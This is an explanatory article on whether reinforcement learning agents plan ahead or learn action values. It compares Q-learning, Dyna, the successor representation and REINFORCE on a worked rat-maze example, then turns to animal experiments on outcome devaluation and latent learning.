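# Do reinforcement learning agents plan ahead or learn action values from past rewards?

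## What it means to plan and to learn values

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, can learn from reward which actions to take. The agent can choose in two broad ways. In "model-based" choice, it predicts where each action would lead and adds up the reward it expects along the way. This requires a model, meaning knowledge of where actions lead and what reward follows. In "model-free" choice, the agent uses a stored score for each action, built up from what followed that action in the past, or stored tendencies to act.

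A commuter drives home over a bridge every evening. One day she hears on the radio that the bridge is shut. If she plans her route, she works out that the bridge road now leads to a long detour and takes the ring road instead, even though she has never encountered the closure herself. If she relies on the value she has learned from years of quick trips, she heads for the bridge as usual, because she hasn't yet had a slow trip that would change that value. Most people do both at different times. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv describe a person who has just moved house and can work out a new route home from work, but takes the turn to the old address when distracted by a conversation.

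### Reward, return and action value

In reinforcement learning, the state is the agent's situation as far as the agent can tell. For the commuter, this is the car's position and perhaps the news on the radio. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state, such as a turn. After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. Here, the commuter's reward for each stretch of road is minus the number of minutes it takes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

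What the agent should increase is the return, the sum of rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the tenth step from now counts for about 39% as much as the same reward on the next step. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. A drive home ends, so γ can be 1, and the return is then minus the length of the trip.

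The action value, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s. It depends on what the agent does afterwards, so each policy has its own set of action values. The best policy's values matter most for choice, because an agent that knew them could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest value in every state.

Suppose it takes 5 minutes to get from the office to a junction by the river and 10 more to get home over the bridge, while the ring road takes 22 minutes in total. If a route's value is its negative travel time in minutes, the bridge road has a value of −15 and the ring road −22. When the bridge is shut, the only way home from the junction is a 30-minute detour, so the true value of turning towards the bridge falls to −35.

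### The Bellman equation

Action values have a property that nearly every method in the field exploits. The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, so the value of an action is tied to the values of the actions that can follow it. Richard Bellman and others worked this out in the mid-1950s, in the theory of optimal control. For the best policy, the Bellman equation is

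Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′,r | s,a) × [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

The sum is over every possible next state s′ and reward r, p is the probability of each pair, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. An action's value is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the best action after that, averaged over the possible outcomes. For an agent with some other policy, an average over the actions it would take replaces the maximum.

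Suppose the bridge shuts without warning one evening in five. The value of turning towards it is then −5 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30) = −19, so the bridge road is still the better choice.

A planner computes the right-hand side of the equation. Its model gives it an estimate of p, and it can replace each later value with that value's own right-hand side, repeating this until the calculation reaches home or it stops early and uses a rough estimate. When the commuter hears the radio, she changes one entry in her model, recomputes, gets −35, and turns towards the ring road the same evening.

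A model-free learner has no p. It has only the transition that actually occurred, and it uses that one sample in place of the average. One common rule is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The bracket is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the value of the next state, minus the value the agent expected. The step size α sets how far the old value moves. Suppose α is one half, and the commuter ignores the radio and always picks the action with the higher stored value. On the first evening, she reaches the junction in the usual 5 minutes. This produces no error, because the junction's stored value is still −10. The detour then produces an error that lowers the junction's value to −20. On the second evening, that lower value reduces the stored value of turning towards the bridge from −15 to −20, which is still higher than the ring road's −22. The third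 evening reduces it to −25, so on the fourth she takes the ring road.

So she sits through the detour three times, while the planner avoids it altogether. But both are estimating the same number. If she had kept taking the bridge road while the closure lasted, her stored value would have approached −35, the figure the planner reached immediately. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat searching a tree of possibilities and learning from experienced transitions as approximate ways of solving this same equation. They describe the optimal action values as a cache of the results of one-step searches, so an agent that already has the right values gains nothing by looking ahead.

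In a stable world, a good planner and a good value learner make the same choices after enough practice, so we can't tell from those choices which method an agent uses. Even the road closure may not distinguish them. A commuter who has heard many such reports could have stored a separate value for "at the office, bridge reported shut", and would then turn the right way without predicting anything. We can learn much about her method from her choice only if the change is new to her.

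In practice, neither method finds the exact answer. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the Bellman equation for it would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018. Planning methods therefore stop searching early, and learning methods generalise from positions already encountered.

### A forecast made from past rewards

An action value is a forecast of future reward, although the phrase "values learned from past rewards" can suggest a running tally. In a small example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random on a grid of 25 squares, with a discount rate of 0.9 and a penalty of −1 whenever it tries to step off the edge. Square A gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a square on the bottom edge. Square B gives 5 and sends it to a square further in. The value of A is 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the agent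 is then likely to run into the edge. The value of B is 5.3, more than its immediate reward, because the agent has a fair chance of reaching A or B again from where it lands.

Learned values can for this reason produce behaviour that looks like foresight. Sutton and Barto describe a noughts-and-crosses program that learns the chance of winning from each position by playing many games. It comes to set traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent, without any model of that opponent and without searching through sequences of moves. (It does use the rules of the game to see which position each of its own moves would produce, so it is not model-free through and through.)

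The learned forecast contains no record of how it was made, and Drummond and Niv attribute the inflexibility of model-free choice to this. The commuter's −15 doesn't separate the 5 minutes to the junction from the 10 more that the bridge takes, so when she hears about the bridge, she can't correct just that part of the number. She has to drive the road again and experience the error. The stored value is a forecast, but it assumes that the future will go as the past did.

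A value backup updates the value of an earlier state using the value of a later one. It is easy to confuse with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. A value backup works backwards through time, so the junction's value changes first, and then the value of the turn that leads to it. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers of a network and calculates how much each connection contributed to an error in the output. Many systems use both. When a network stores the values, the backup supplies a target for the output, and backpropagation adjusts the connections to bring the output closer to that target. Both model-free and model-based methods use backups. A chess program that searches ahead passes values back from the positions at the end of its search to the moves it is choosing between, and then usually discards those values.

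### Three questions in one

The question of whether an agent plans or learns values combines three things that can vary independently: what the agent stores, when it computes, and what kind of experience it learns from.

An agent may store action values, a model, action tendencies that predict nothing (such as "at the office, turn left"), or all three. The model can be a full table of probabilities or a program that simulates outcomes, and the agent can plan with either. In Sutton and Barto's example of a dozen dice, a program that simulates a throw is easy to write, while listing every possible total with its probability takes more work and is more prone to error.

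Agents that have a model also differ in when they use it. An agent can use its model after it arrives in a state, to pick one action there, or beforehand, to improve stored values that it will later look up. Sutton and Barto call these decision-time planning and background planning. In everyday speech, planning usually means the decision-time kind. A commuter who hears the news at lunch, goes over the drive in her head and revises her stored values has used her model in advance. At six o'clock she will make the correct turn from those values, without using the model again.

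The update rule above takes in a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and it works the same way whether these come from the road or from a model's simulation of the road. For Sutton and Barto, the only difference between learning and planning is that learning uses real experience while planning uses simulated experience, and both apply the same backups. Most psychologists use "planning" in a narrower sense, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in usage.

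Planning ahead and learning values from past rewards are not the only options. The lunchtime commuter, for example, chooses using stored values that she did not learn from rewards.

The main reason to expect such mixtures is that planning can take a lot of computation. Computing an expected return exactly requires averaging over every possible future path, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* reports that researchers widely believe the brain avoids some of this computation by relying on values it has computed beforehand. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of the animal and human evidence, notes that searching a deep tree also puts a heavy load on working memory. Stored values take little computation to use, but they require much experience to learn accurately and more to correct if they become wrong.

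### The training algorithm and the trained system

Artificial agents require a further distinction, between the algorithm that trains a system and the computation the system performs once trained. "Model-free" ordinarily describes the training algorithm, meaning that the rule for adjusting the system uses experienced rewards and no model of the environment. The trained system does not necessarily choose by simple lookup. Sutton and Barto define a policy broadly enough to cover both a lookup table and an extensive computation such as a search. If a large network is the policy, and predicting consequences would earn it more reward, then model-free training could in principle produce a network that predicts consequences internally. Knowing that a particular network was trained with a model-free algorithm is not enough to tell whether it does this.

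Planning and learning values can also be visibly separate parts of one program. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned the values of positions by backups over many games against itself. To choose a move, it searched ahead, using the known odds of the dice and assuming that its opponent would play whatever TD-Gammon itself rated best for that side. Tesauro found that deeper search gave better moves and took longer. TD-Gammon both planned and learned values, and its search used the learned values to judge the positions where it stopped.

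### Where the two pictures come from

The ideas of planning and of learning values from reward both predate the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had studied how cats and other animals learn by trial and error, set out his "law of effect" in 1911, which states that a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection. Drummond and Niv explain that, on this view, the reward strengthens a link between stimulus and response but is not part of what the animal learns. A rat that presses a lever need not know that the lever brings food. Edward Tolman, by contrast, argued in 1948 that animals build a "cognitive map" of their environment, which they can use later to reach a goal, even by a route they have not taken before. He based this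 partly on experiments in which rats seemed to learn a maze before it held any food.

"Model-free" and "model-based" are computing terms. In that field, research on trial-and-error learning and on optimal control developed mostly separately until Chris Watkins brought them fully together in 1989. Sutton and Barto credit Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan with first connecting the terms to psychology, in 2005, by pairing model-free learning with habits and model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour. Drummond and Niv accordingly treat model-free choice as a formal version of Thorndike's theory and model-based choice as a formal version of Tolman's. The match with Thorndike is looser, because his law describes a response growing stronger, which is closer to a stored action tendency than to an action value, and includes no numerical forecast of future reward.

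## How five algorithms handle the same maze

A small maze can show how the main algorithms differ. A rat starts at a fork, where left leads to room A and right leads to room B. In A, the left exit leads to cheese, worth 10, and the right exit to an empty box. In B, the left exit leads to carrots, worth 8, and the right exit to another empty box. The trip then ends, and the experimenter carries the rat back to the start. The first turn earns nothing and there is no discounting, so the return from a trip is the worth of the food at the end. Sutton and Barto use a maze of this shape, adapted from a 2006 paper by Niv, Joel and Dayan, to explain model-free and model-based choice.

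The best route is to turn left twice, and every algorithm below can learn it. They differ in how quickly they learn it, but they differ much more in what the rat does once the cheese is worth nothing or the exit no longer leads to it.

### Q-learning

The commuter who ignored the radio was using Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. A Q-learner stores one action value for each action in each state, or six for this maze. After every step, the rat updates one of them with the commuter's rule, Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ, where the prediction error δ is r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

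Here γ is 1 and the step size (learning rate) α is 0.5, so each update moves a value halfway to its target. No actions follow a food box, so the maximum there counts as 0.

Suppose all six values start at zero and the rat happens to go left twice. The first turn brings no reward and leads to room A, whose values are both zero, so the error is zero and the start's left value stays at 0. In room A the rat goes left and finds the cheese. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and A's left value rises to 5. On the second trip, A's left value is already 5 when the rat makes the first turn, so the start's left value rises to 2.5. By the third trip, A's left value is 7.5, so the start's left value moves halfway from 2.5 to 7.5 and reaches 5.

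| Left-left trips so far | Start, left | Room A, left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 8.13 | 9.69 |

After n trips, the start's left value is 10 × (1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ), or about 9.9 after ten trips. The value doesn't change on the first trip, although the rat eats the cheese moments after turning left. Each update uses information from only one step ahead, so the effect of a reward moves back by one choice per trip. In a maze with ten choices in a row, the value of the first choice would stay at zero until the tenth trip.

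Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which an agent corrects a prediction using a later prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome. Sutton and Barto write that if they had to pick one idea as central and new to reinforcement learning, it would be TD learning.

The rat also has to try turning right. After the second trip, the start's left value is 2.5 and its right value is 0, so a rat that always chose the action with the higher value would never find the carrots. This doesn't reduce its reward here, but if the cheese and the carrots changed places, it would settle for 8 forever. A common remedy is to choose at random on a small fraction of steps. Q-learning converges on the best policy's action values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the step size appropriately.

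These random turns don't lower the values of earlier actions, because the rule uses the highest value among the next actions. If a trained rat leaves room A by the right-hand exit and finds nothing, the value of going left at the start stays at 10, since A's best exit is still worth 10. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. A rat that chooses at random on one step in ten will leave A by the wrong exit 5% of the time, so under Sarsa the value of going left at the start stays around 9.5.

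That difference can change behaviour. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. The Q-learner learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so its random steps sometimes make it fall. The Sarsa agent learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward as long as the random steps continue.

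### Carrying reward back in one trip

Other model-free methods can update the start's value on the very first trip. In Monte Carlo learning, the agent waits until the trip ends and then updates every action along the way from the full return, G, that followed it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [G − Q(s,a)]

After the first left-left trip, G is 10 for both turns, so both left values rise to 5. Both reach 7.5 after the next trip and 8.75 after the one following it.

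The drawback is that a full return includes the effects of every later accident. Suppose a fully trained rat turns left at the start, then accidentally takes the right exit from A. The return is 0, so Monte Carlo learning cuts the value of turning left at the start from 10 to 5. The rat goes for the carrots next time, even though its first turn was correct.

A Monte Carlo learner must also finish the trip before it learns anything. Sutton and Barto describe a driver who expects a 30-minute journey home and, 25 minutes in, is stuck in traffic with another 25 minutes to go. TD learning immediately moves the 30-minute estimate towards 50, while Monte Carlo learning leaves it unchanged until the driver gets home.

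Eligibility traces allow anything between one-step TD learning and Monte Carlo learning. The agent keeps a temporary mark, e(s,a), on each action it has recently taken. The mark starts at 1 and shrinks at every later step by a factor of γλ, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. When a prediction error occurs, the agent applies it to all the marked actions at once, in proportion to their marks:

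Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α δ e(s,a)

When the rat finds the cheese on its first left-left trip, the mark on the start's left turn has faded to λ. The error of 10 raises the value of turning left at A by 5 and the value of turning left at the start by 5λ. With λ = 0 the start's value doesn't change, as in Q-learning, and with λ = 1 it rises by 5, as in Monte Carlo learning.

The two extremes are connected in this way because a Monte Carlo error is a sum of prediction errors. As long as the stored values stay fixed during the trip, the return minus the start's value equals the prediction error at the start plus the discounted errors at later steps. An agent that adds up those errors as they occur therefore reaches the same total as one that waits until the end to calculate it. When Sutton and Barto compared settings of λ on a random walk along a row of 19 states, intermediate settings gave the most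 accurate values.

### Searching the tree

A planner stores a model of the maze, with one part for where each turn leads and another for what each food is worth. At the start, the rat uses the model to follow every possible sequence of turns. Left-left gives a reward of 10, left-right 0, right-left 8 and right-right 0. The rat then works backward from these rewards to value the first turn. Room A is worth the better of 10 and 0, and room B the better of 8 and 0, so turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 8.

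The planner has an exact model after four trips, one to each box. After the same four trips, the Q-learner's value for turning left at the start would be at most 2.5. The planner can also combine what it learned separately about each connection and the worth of each food, without having travelled the whole route.

Planning takes more computation as the number of choices grows. With b actions in each state and d choices in a row, a full search follows bᵈ sequences. With two actions in each state, two choices make 4 sequences, ten make 1,024 and twenty make just over a million. Chance adds more branches. If each turn could end in any of three places, ten choices would produce 6¹⁰ sequences, or about 60 million.

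A planner can reduce its work by computing a room's value once and reusing it for every sequence that passes through that room. It can also stop at a fixed depth and use an estimate of the value beyond it, which may be learned, as in TD-Gammon. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, an error in an estimate 20 steps ahead shrinks to about 12% of its size in the value of the current choice. In the rat's maze, where γ is 1, the error would not shrink.

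A planner can also estimate an action's value by sampling. It simulates many trips to the end, called rollouts, using a simple rule to pick the turns, and averages their results. Monte Carlo tree search also sends more of the simulated trips down the branches that have done well so far. Sutton and Barto credit this method with most of the progress in computer Go from weak amateur level in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015.

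Sampling helps most when an action has many possible outcomes. Sutton and Barto analyse an action whose next states are all equally likely and already have correct values. Averaging over every next state removes all the error in the action's value. With 1,000 next states, averaging over a sample of 50 leaves about 14% of the error by their formula, but takes a twentieth of the computation.

Mistakes in the model also compound with depth, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose each predicted step has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A two-step prediction is entirely right about 90% of the time, a ten-step prediction about 60% and a twenty-step prediction about 36%. Real errors may not be independent, and some are harmless (confusing the two empty boxes doesn't reduce the rat's reward). But one early error can make the rest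 of a long calculation irrelevant.

Taking the highest of several uncertain predictions also introduces a bias, because that prediction is likely to be an overestimate. Q-learning has the same problem. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, turning right earns a reward of 0 and turning left loses 0.1 on average. But left leads to many options with noisy rewards, and some of them look good by luck, so a Q-learning agent strongly favours left early in training.

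The rat corrects some overestimates by acting on them. If its model wrongly lists food worth 12 in room B, the rat goes there, finds 8 and changes the entry. Underestimates can last because they may keep the rat away from the room. If the experimenter secretly replaces the carrots in room B with fish worth 15, the model still lists 8, so the rat keeps going left and never finds the fish.

### When the cheese loses its worth

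Suppose the Q-learner and the planner have both learned the original maze thoroughly. At the start, the Q-learner's values are 10 for left and 8 for right, and the planner's model is exact. The experimenter then feeds each rat cheese outside the maze until it wants no more, so cheese is now worth 0. The exits still lead to the same places. Each rat then returns to the start.

The planner changes the worth of cheese from 10 to 0. Its search now gives 0 for left and 8 for right, and it turns right on the first trip.

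It can do this only because its model stores "the left exit leads to cheese" and "cheese is worth 10" as separate facts. If the model stored only "the left exit gives 10", the meal outside the maze would not change that entry. The rat would turn left, find nothing it wanted, correct the entry and turn right on the next trip.

The Q-learner has no separate entry for cheese. On its first trip, it turns left and the error is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0, because room A still has a value of 10. Inside A it receives 0 where it expected 10, so A's left value falls to 5. The start's left value is still 10, so it turns left again on the second trip. The error as it enters A is now 0 + 5 − 10 = −5, and the start's left value falls to 7.5. Because 7.5 is below 8, it turns right on the third trip.

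Even with α = 1, the Q-learner would need both of those left trips, since the first changes only room A's value. With α = 0.1, it would need nine. A Monte Carlo learner needs only one, because the return of 0 cuts the start's left value from 10 to 5. An agent with eligibility traces also needs only one if λ is above 0.4, since the first trip lowers that value to 10 − 5λ. But none of these agents can avoid the first trip, because they learn only from rewards they receive in the maze.

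The Q-learner also stops correcting itself too early. Turning left is now worth 0, but its stored value stays at 7.5 because the rat no longer goes that way. If the value of the carrots later fell to 7, the rat would eventually try the cheese again.

### Dyna

A Q-learner could avoid the wasted trips if it had a model to practise on. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a class of designs that apply one learning process alternately to the world and to a learned model of it. A Dyna agent uses its model in advance, then chooses by looking up its stored action values.

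In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, after each real step the agent updates the action value, records the outcome in the model, and then replays several earlier steps. To replay a step, it picks a state and an action it has tried there, looks up the outcome in the model, and applies the Q-learning rule as if it had just taken that step.

Suppose the Dyna rat, like the others, learns outside the maze that the cheese is now worth 0. To use this information, it needs a model like the planner's, which stores the cheese separately from its worth. Dyna-Q's usual table stores each reward only as a number. Before its next trip, the rat replays the left-left route once, backwards. It starts with A's left exit, where the model now predicts a reward of 0, and the value falls from 10 to 5. Then it replays the start's left turn, which leads to a room now worth 5, and that value falls from 10 to 7.5. The Q-learner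 needed two wasted trips to reach 7.5, but the Dyna rat reaches it before its next trip and turns right on that trip.

The order of replay affects how quickly the start's value changes. In a forward pass, the rat updates the start while room A still has a value of 10, so the start's value doesn't change until the second pass. If the rat picks at random from the six state-action pairs, it has to draw A's left exit and, later, the start's left turn. That takes twelve draws on average, while backward replay takes two. The model must also be up to date. If the rat replays its old trips exactly as they happened, with a reward of 10 for the cheese, every error is zero and no value changes.

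Prioritized sweeping is a general way to replay in a useful order. The agent keeps a queue of actions whose values would change if updated, with the largest changes first. After updating an action's value, it checks which actions lead to the state where that action is taken, and queues those whose values would now change too. Sutton and Barto report that in maze tasks this often finds the best routes 5 to 10 times faster than random replay.

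An agent can also need fewer updates if it concentrates on the states it is likely to visit. On a small simulated racetrack, a car can reach 9,115 states, but only 599 matter if it follows an optimal policy. An agent that updated only the states it passed through on its practice laps found a near-optimal policy after about 127,600 updates, compared with about 252,800 for sweeping through every state.

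Dyna also speeds up ordinary learning, because the agent learns more from each real step. Sutton and Barto ran Dyna-Q in a maze of 47 squares. Without replay, the agent took about 25 trips to get close to the shortest route. With 5 replayed steps for each real one, it took about 5 trips, and with 50 it took 3.

The replayed experience comes from the model, so errors in the model also affect the values. In another of their mazes, a shorter path opened up after 3,000 steps while the old one stayed open. The Dyna-Q agent never found it, because its model contained no shortcut and each round of replay reinforced the old route. The agent did find the shortcut once its simulated rewards, but not its real ones, included a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The bonus was κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the last real attempt and κ (kappa) is a small constant.

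The quality of a Dyna agent's choices depends on its most recent replay. If the rat goes straight from eating cheese to the maze, with no time to replay, it turns left.

### The successor representation

The successor representation reacts to the worthless cheese without either replay or a search. It comes from Peter Dayan, who showed that a value can be split into how often the agent will visit each place and what it receives there. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition

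M(s,s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The sum runs over all future steps t, and I is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at that step and 0 if it is not. So M(s,s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent expects to make, starting from s and following its current policy, with later visits discounted. If R(s′) is the reward in state s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

To choose between turns, the rat can keep a list of expected visits for each action. After training, the list for turning left at the start shows one visit to room A, one to the cheese and none to the carrots or the empty boxes. The list for turning right shows one visit to room B and one to the carrots. The rat multiplies the expected visits to each place by what that place is worth and adds the results, which gives 10 for left and 8 for right.

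When the cheese becomes worthless, the expected visits stay the same, but left is now worth 1 × 0 = 0 and right is still worth 1 × 8 = 8, so the rat turns right at once. *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several types of reward, makes the same point for any number of states. An agent that has stored the whole table M can multiply M by the new rewards and immediately get correct values for its current policy.

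The rat can learn its lists without a model of where each turn leads. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* explains how TD learning can do this by using visits in place of rewards. If the lists start at zero, then over three left-left trips the expected visits to the cheese after a left turn at the start are 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying these by 10 gives the Q-learner's values of 0, 2.5 and 5. So the rat learns the maze no faster than the Q-learner, but it stores the route to the cheese separately from how much the cheese is worth.

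It does not store the parts of the route separately, which causes trouble when the route changes. Suppose a fully trained rat still wants cheese, but the experimenter alters the passage behind room A's left exit so that it leads to an empty box. She places the rat directly in room A, where it goes left once and finds nothing. She then returns it to the start, where the best choice is now to turn right. A planner would make that choice after changing one connection in its model and finding that left leads to nothing.

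The rat with the successor representation turns left. Its visit to room A lowered the expected visits to the cheese through A's left exit from 1 to 0.5, but its list for the start still has one visit, so left is worth 1 × 10 = 10. That list changes only when the rat turns left at the start and arrives in room A. The expected visits then fall to 0.75, left is worth 7.5, and the rat turns right on the next trip.

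A Q-learner in the same experiment goes through the same values, 5 in room A and then 7.5 at the start, so the successor representation has no advantage over stored action values after a change of route. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes this as a general weakness of model-free methods, which have to relearn their policy when the environment's dynamics change. A Dyna rat can again avoid the wasted trip by replaying the route before it sets out.

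*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* calls these two kinds of test "reward revaluation", where the outcome's reward changes, and "transition revaluation", where the path to the outcome changes. In this maze, a planner passes both, while the successor representation passes only reward revaluation.

The successor representation also fails after some changes of reward, because its lists describe the old policy. Suppose the cheese is worthless, and the experimenter puts the rat straight into the box behind A's right exit, where it finds sugar worth 12. The best route is now left and then right. But the trained rat never left room A by that exit, so its list for turning left at the start has no visits to the sugar. It values turning left at 1 × 0 + 0 × 12 = 0 and goes to the carrots.

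### REINFORCE

Q-learning, planning, Dyna and the successor representation all choose by comparing values. In a policy gradient method, the agent stores tendencies to act and adjusts them directly. The classic example is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. At the end of a trip, the agent goes through the actions it took and changes the parameters θ (theta) of its policy:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a|s)

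Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇ ln π(a|s) points in the direction that makes this action more probable. G is the return that followed. The higher the return, the more the update raises the probability of repeating the action.

In the maze, let the rat have a preference for each turn, and let h be its preference for left minus its preference for right. The probability of turning left at the start is

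π(left) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ)

A gap h of 0 gives a 50% chance of turning left, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. With α = 0.5, the REINFORCE rule raises the gap by G × π(right) after a left turn and lowers it by G × π(left) after a right turn.

Suppose the rat has learned to turn left 90% of the time, and the cheese then becomes worthless. Each left turn now gets a return of 0, so the update is 0 × 0.1 = 0 and the rat's preferences don't change, however many times it turns left. They change only when it happens to turn right and reaches the carrots. That trip lowers the gap between its preferences for left and right by 8 × 0.9 = 7.2, after which it turns right more than 99% of the time.

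This happens because the rule compares each return with zero. Any positive return strengthens the preference for the actions that led to it, even when something better is available. An untrained rat that found the carrots first would turn right 98% of the time after that trip. If the cheese made the rat sick, for a return of −5, each left trip would weaken its preference for turning left.

The usual remedy is a baseline, b(s), which the agent subtracts from the return:

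θ ← θ + α [G − b(s)] ∇ ln π(a|s)

A natural baseline is the agent's own estimate of the return from that state. The trained rat expects about 10 at the start, so a return of 0 now counts as −10. The first left trip lowers the gap by 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the probability of turning left falls from 90% to 77%. If the rat then moves its baseline halfway towards each new return, the baseline falls to 5 and then to 2.5. The next two left trips lower the probability to 51% and then 23%.

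The baseline does not change the average update. When the rat goes left 90% of the time and there is no baseline, the gap doesn't change on nine trips in ten and falls by 7.2 on the tenth, an average fall of 0.72 per trip. With a baseline of 10, the gap falls by 1 on each of the nine left trips. On the tenth, the carrots bring 8, which is 2 below the baseline, so the gap rises by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The average fall is again 0.72. Sutton and Barto prove that this holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1.

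A good baseline reduces the variance of the updates. The rat makes many small corrections instead of waiting for one large one, and in Sutton and Barto's test on a short corridor, REINFORCE learned much faster with a baseline than without. The benefit is small when the policy almost always chooses the same action. If the rat turns left 99% of the time, the first disappointing trip lowers the gap by only 0.1. If it keeps turning left, its baseline falls almost to 0 while the probability of turning left is still about 98.8%. After that, the rat must again wait for a chance trip to the carrots.

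An actor–critic method replaces the full return with the next reward plus the value of the next state. The agent can then learn during the trip, but it has the same one-step delay as Q-learning. On the first trip after the cheese loses its worth, the error at the start is zero because room A still has a value of 10.

### The methods compared

The table shows how many trips a fully trained rat makes to the left before it switches to the carrots. The step size is 0.5, and only the REINFORCE rat makes random turns. In the first test, the rat learns outside the maze that cheese is worth nothing. In the second, it still wants cheese, but it sees on a single visit to room A that the left exit now leads to an empty box.

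| Method | What it stores | When it computes | Left trips after the cheese becomes worthless | Left trips after the exit changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Action values | After each step | Two | One |
| Monte Carlo learning | Action values | At the end of each trip | One | One |
| Eligibility traces | Action values and fading marks on recent actions | After each step | One if λ is above 0.4, otherwise two | One |
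| Tree search | A model | At each choice | None | None |
| Dyna | Action values and a model | After each step and during replay | None if it replays first | None if it replays first |
| Successor representation | Expected visits and the worth of each place | After each step, with a multiplication at each choice | None | One |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | Preferences for actions | At the end of each trip | No fixed number, since only a chance trip to the carrots changes its preference | The same |
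| REINFORCE with a baseline | Preferences and an expected return for each state | At the end of each trip | Varies, with fewer if its preference was weak | The same |

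## Experiments that change an outcome or a route

Outcome devaluation, the best-known revaluation test, is a version of the worthless-cheese test that psychologists have given real rats since the early 1980s. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by following a meal of pellets with a drug that makes the rat ill. The rat then returns to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses.

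The rat never presses the lever during the second stage, so no prediction error can change the stored value of pressing. A planner can still adjust, provided that it knows pressing brings pellets and can judge pellets by its current needs when it decides whether to press (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*).

The final stage has to run without pellets, a procedure known as extinction. Suppose a rat that learns action values has a stored value of 10 for pressing, a step size of 0.1, and pellets that are now worth −5. If pressing still brought pellets, the stored value would fall below zero after 11 presses, so over a test of several minutes the rat would look much like a planner.

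Extinction creates a smaller problem, because unrewarded presses also lower a stored value. After five of them, the value in this example falls from 10 to about 5.9, whether or not the food has been devalued. Experimenters therefore compare pressing for devalued food with pressing for food that the rat still wants. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* that a model-free learner slows down in extinction only because the rewards have stopped. A planner slows down further if it no longer wants the food.

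### Learning a maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day and steadily improved. Another never found food and improved little. The third found no food until day 11. On day 12 it performed as well as the group that had always found food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it until the food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning.

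Stimulus–response theorists such as Thorndike had trouble explaining the result. One-step Q-learning can't easily explain it either, because the effect of the food would move back by only one choice a day, whereas a planner could use the whole route on day 12.

However, the rats had run the maze to the food once before they improved on day 12. A Monte Carlo learner could have updated every choice after that one trip, although it would also have raised the values of any wrong turns it took. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, notes that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, so the rats may have stored weak values for the correct turns before they found food. The experiment is good evidence that rats can learn a route without a food reward, but weaker evidence that they plan at each junction.

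Tolman's best-known test of a changed route has weaker support. In the 1940s, he and his colleagues trained 56 rats to follow a winding path to a reward, then blocked the path to see whether they would take a shortcut they had never used. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence of shortcutting. The only lamp in the room stood behind the reward, so a rat could have headed in roughly the right direction without a map by walking towards the light.

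### Devalued food and long practice

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a more carefully controlled test in 1981. Their rats received two types of food, one that they earned by pressing a lever and another that arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then devalued the earned food for one group and the free food for the other. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) reports that the rats pressed less when the earned food had been devalued than when the free food had. If the treatment had only made the rats sluggish or nervous, both groups should have pressed less.

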